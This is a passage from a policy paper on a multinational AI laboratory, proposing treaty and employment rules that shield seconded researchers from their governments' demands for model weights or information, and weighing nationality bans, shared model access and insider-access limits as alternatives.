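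2. No duty under a member's law to assist intelligence or security services applies to anything that paragraph 1 forbids. Each member shall enact this rule in its own law before it lends staff.
3. Staff members who refuse such a request, or report it to the laboratory, act in an official capacity. They are immune from arrest and legal process for doing so in every member state, including their own, and no secrecy law forbids the report.
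4. No member shall penalize a staff member or their relatives for a refusal or report. If the staff member cannot safely return home, the laboratory shall provide a post or equivalent pay for five years, and the host state shall grant residence to the household.
5. These rules continue to apply after a staff member leaves.
6. If an independent panel finds that a member has probably broken these rules, the laboratory shall suspend that member's access to unreleased models until the member has remedied the breach.

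Suppose China has joined the lab and enacted the exemption. Eight months into a secondment, a security officer asks a researcher from a Chinese state institute to copy the weights of an unreleased model. The request breaches paragraph 1 even if the officer calls it a favour. Under paragraph 2 the researcher has no duty to help, so a refusal can hardly obstruct lawful intelligence work. Paragraph 3 allows the researcher to tell the lab the same day. If the institute then cancels the researcher's post at home, this breaches paragraph 4, because the institute counts as part of the member. Paragraph 5 keeps the protection in force after the researcher goes home, so the officer gains no legal advantage by waiting until then.

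The clause would change less for an American secondee, who could already refuse an informal request. It would add protection against the contractor that lent the secondee, and a prosecutor who wanted the lab's data would have to ask the director. Paragraph 3 uses the words "are immune" because American courts are more willing to apply that kind of wording directly.

The officer would still have ways around the clause. The police could charge the researcher with tax fraud, which has nothing to do with the lab's information. The government could deny that anyone had made a request, which is why paragraph 6 requires only that a breach be probable. If China had not joined, as it has not joined EFAI, the clause would not bind it. The researcher could then rely only on the post, pay and residence that the lab and the host state could provide.

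EFAI's statutes could not create all of these protections. The founders could promise not to question staff and could fund the guaranteed posts, but the exemption, the immunity and the right of residence would need legislation or a treaty.

### Excluding some nationalities

A lab could avoid much of the problem by not hiring citizens of states that impose broad duties to assist. It could adopt such a rule quickly, at little expense, and without any foreign government's cooperation. Worries about adding more countries are common even among supporters of joint projects. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recognizes that Washington may fear that including allies would make successful espionage more likely. Forethought's 2026 note also lists harder information security as a drawback of having more participants.

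Two recent European convictions suggest that a ban based on nationality might work only in some cases. A ban on Russian citizens would have kept out the former ASML engineer, but a ban on Chinese citizens would not have stopped Jian G., the parliamentary aide, because he was a German citizen.

It is hard to measure how much talent a lab would lose by banning researchers of certain nationalities. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A lab cannot use that figure to work out how many people a ban would exclude, because the 87 could include a Chinese citizen at a Canadian university. Petropoulos and colleagues think that nationality requirements would be too damaging for a European lab competing for scarce researchers.

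A ban would also be unfair to people who would have refused, as Yakimetz did. In Canada, where the government has tightened research security, some researchers fear a return to McCarthy-era profiling by nationality, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory (2025). Chinese scientists already at the lab would have reason to wonder whether their colleagues suspected them, and might be less willing to report an approach. A lab that China had joined could not use such a ban without defeating its own purpose.

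A narrower rule would keep much of the benefit. The lab could refuse secondees from states that had not accepted the model clause but still hire citizens of those states directly. This would exclude people whose next job depends on a government that has not accepted the clause, regardless of their nationality.

### Giving every member access

Governments have less reason to steal technology they already receive. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data. Goldstein and Salib propose giving the United States and China the same base model, with a separate version adapted to each country's values. Under Forethought's 2026 proposal, states outside the project would receive cheap access to its models and a share of its equity if they stopped training the most advanced models. The offer is partly meant to discourage theft.

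Shared access could largely remove the demand for weights, because a government that can soon download a model has little reason to press a secondee for it. It would work less well for information that members did not share, such as each country's adapted version. Goldstein and Salib worry that a state might build a better model in secret and share an inferior one. A government with the same worry would want to ask its researchers what their foreign colleagues were holding back. Shared access would also not help a researcher if an officer asked about a colleague's political views.

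Wide access gives outsiders more places from which they could steal the model. Forethought's 2026 note therefore treats weights differently from other benefits. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, at least two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Even Intelsat, for all its openness, had difficulty obtaining technical information from military satellite systems because of American export rules, according to Forethought's study of it. States would probably withhold their most sensitive AI work too, and their intelligence services would remain interested in it.

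### Limiting what one person can reach

A lab could also assume that some staff will comply, willingly or under threat, and limit the damage any one of them can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that background checks may not keep out capable people working for a state, and that a single compromised insider could remove years of research in minutes. It cites a 2024 report by the research organization RAND that prioritized reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems.

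Such limits protect the secondee as well as the lab. A secondee who is unable to comply is much safer than one who refuses, particularly under a law that punishes obstruction. An officer who knows that no single researcher can copy the weights also has less reason to approach one. Of the three alternatives, this one best complements the legal remedies, because it still works if a government breaks its promises and it does not treat staff differently by nationality.

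However, restricting access slows research and conflicts with the culture that Petropoulos and colleagues want, in which information is shared by default. Somebody also has to decide who gets access. In the US-led partnership that Belfield describes, the American national security community would run personnel security. In a lab of equal members, that arrangement would give one government files on everybody else's citizens, so an independent office under the director would be a better choice. The legal remedies would still be needed, because no limit on access can stop researchers from describing their own work to an officer.

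### Why would a state agree?

A government that signed the clause would give up a possible source of information, but only at one lab. It would still receive reports through the lab's assembly and could question the director. The clause would also protect the government's investment. If French intelligence officers could question French staff in private, every other member's officers could question their own nationals, and research that France had helped to pay for would reach several intelligence services.

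Governments have the most reason not to sign when the stakes are highest. An intelligence service that expects advanced AI to affect the military balance will not want to rule out using its best source. Governments may also see their researchers as a source of bargaining power. Forethought's 2026 note lists a threat to ban citizens from working on American AI projects among the ways other states could put pressure on the United States. A government that thinks this way will be slow to promise to leave those citizens alone.

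The bargain would be uneven because China would give up a general duty of assistance that the United States does not have, while the United States could still intercept the lab's communications. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask the United States to promise not to. The UN said the United States gave it such an assurance in 2013, but outsiders had no good way to check it.

Other members could check most of the paperwork behind each promise, but much less of what officers actually did.

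| Remedy | What others could check | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Non-instruction clause | The text and each ratification | Whether officers still call staff |
| Domestic exemption | The published statute | Secret orders that contradict it |
| Immunity | Rulings in public cases | Closed trials and pretexts |
| Employer's undertaking | The contract, recalls and promotions | The real reason for a missed promotion |
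| Direct hire, guaranteed posts and residence | Payrolls and permits | Pressure on relatives |
| Protected reporting | The number of reports | Approaches that nobody reports |
| Ban on questioning | Very little | Conversations at home |

A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that governments were keeping their word or that staff were afraid to report. The lab could ask former secondees about any demands a year after they left, but those living under the government in question might not feel free to answer.

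A lab therefore has good reason to begin with the remedies that it and the host state control: direct hire or a single long term of service, guaranteed posts and residence, a protected reporting channel, and limits on access. It could then open more sensitive work to secondees from states that had passed the exemption. This would give governments a reason to pass it, and the lab would not have to trust them before they did.
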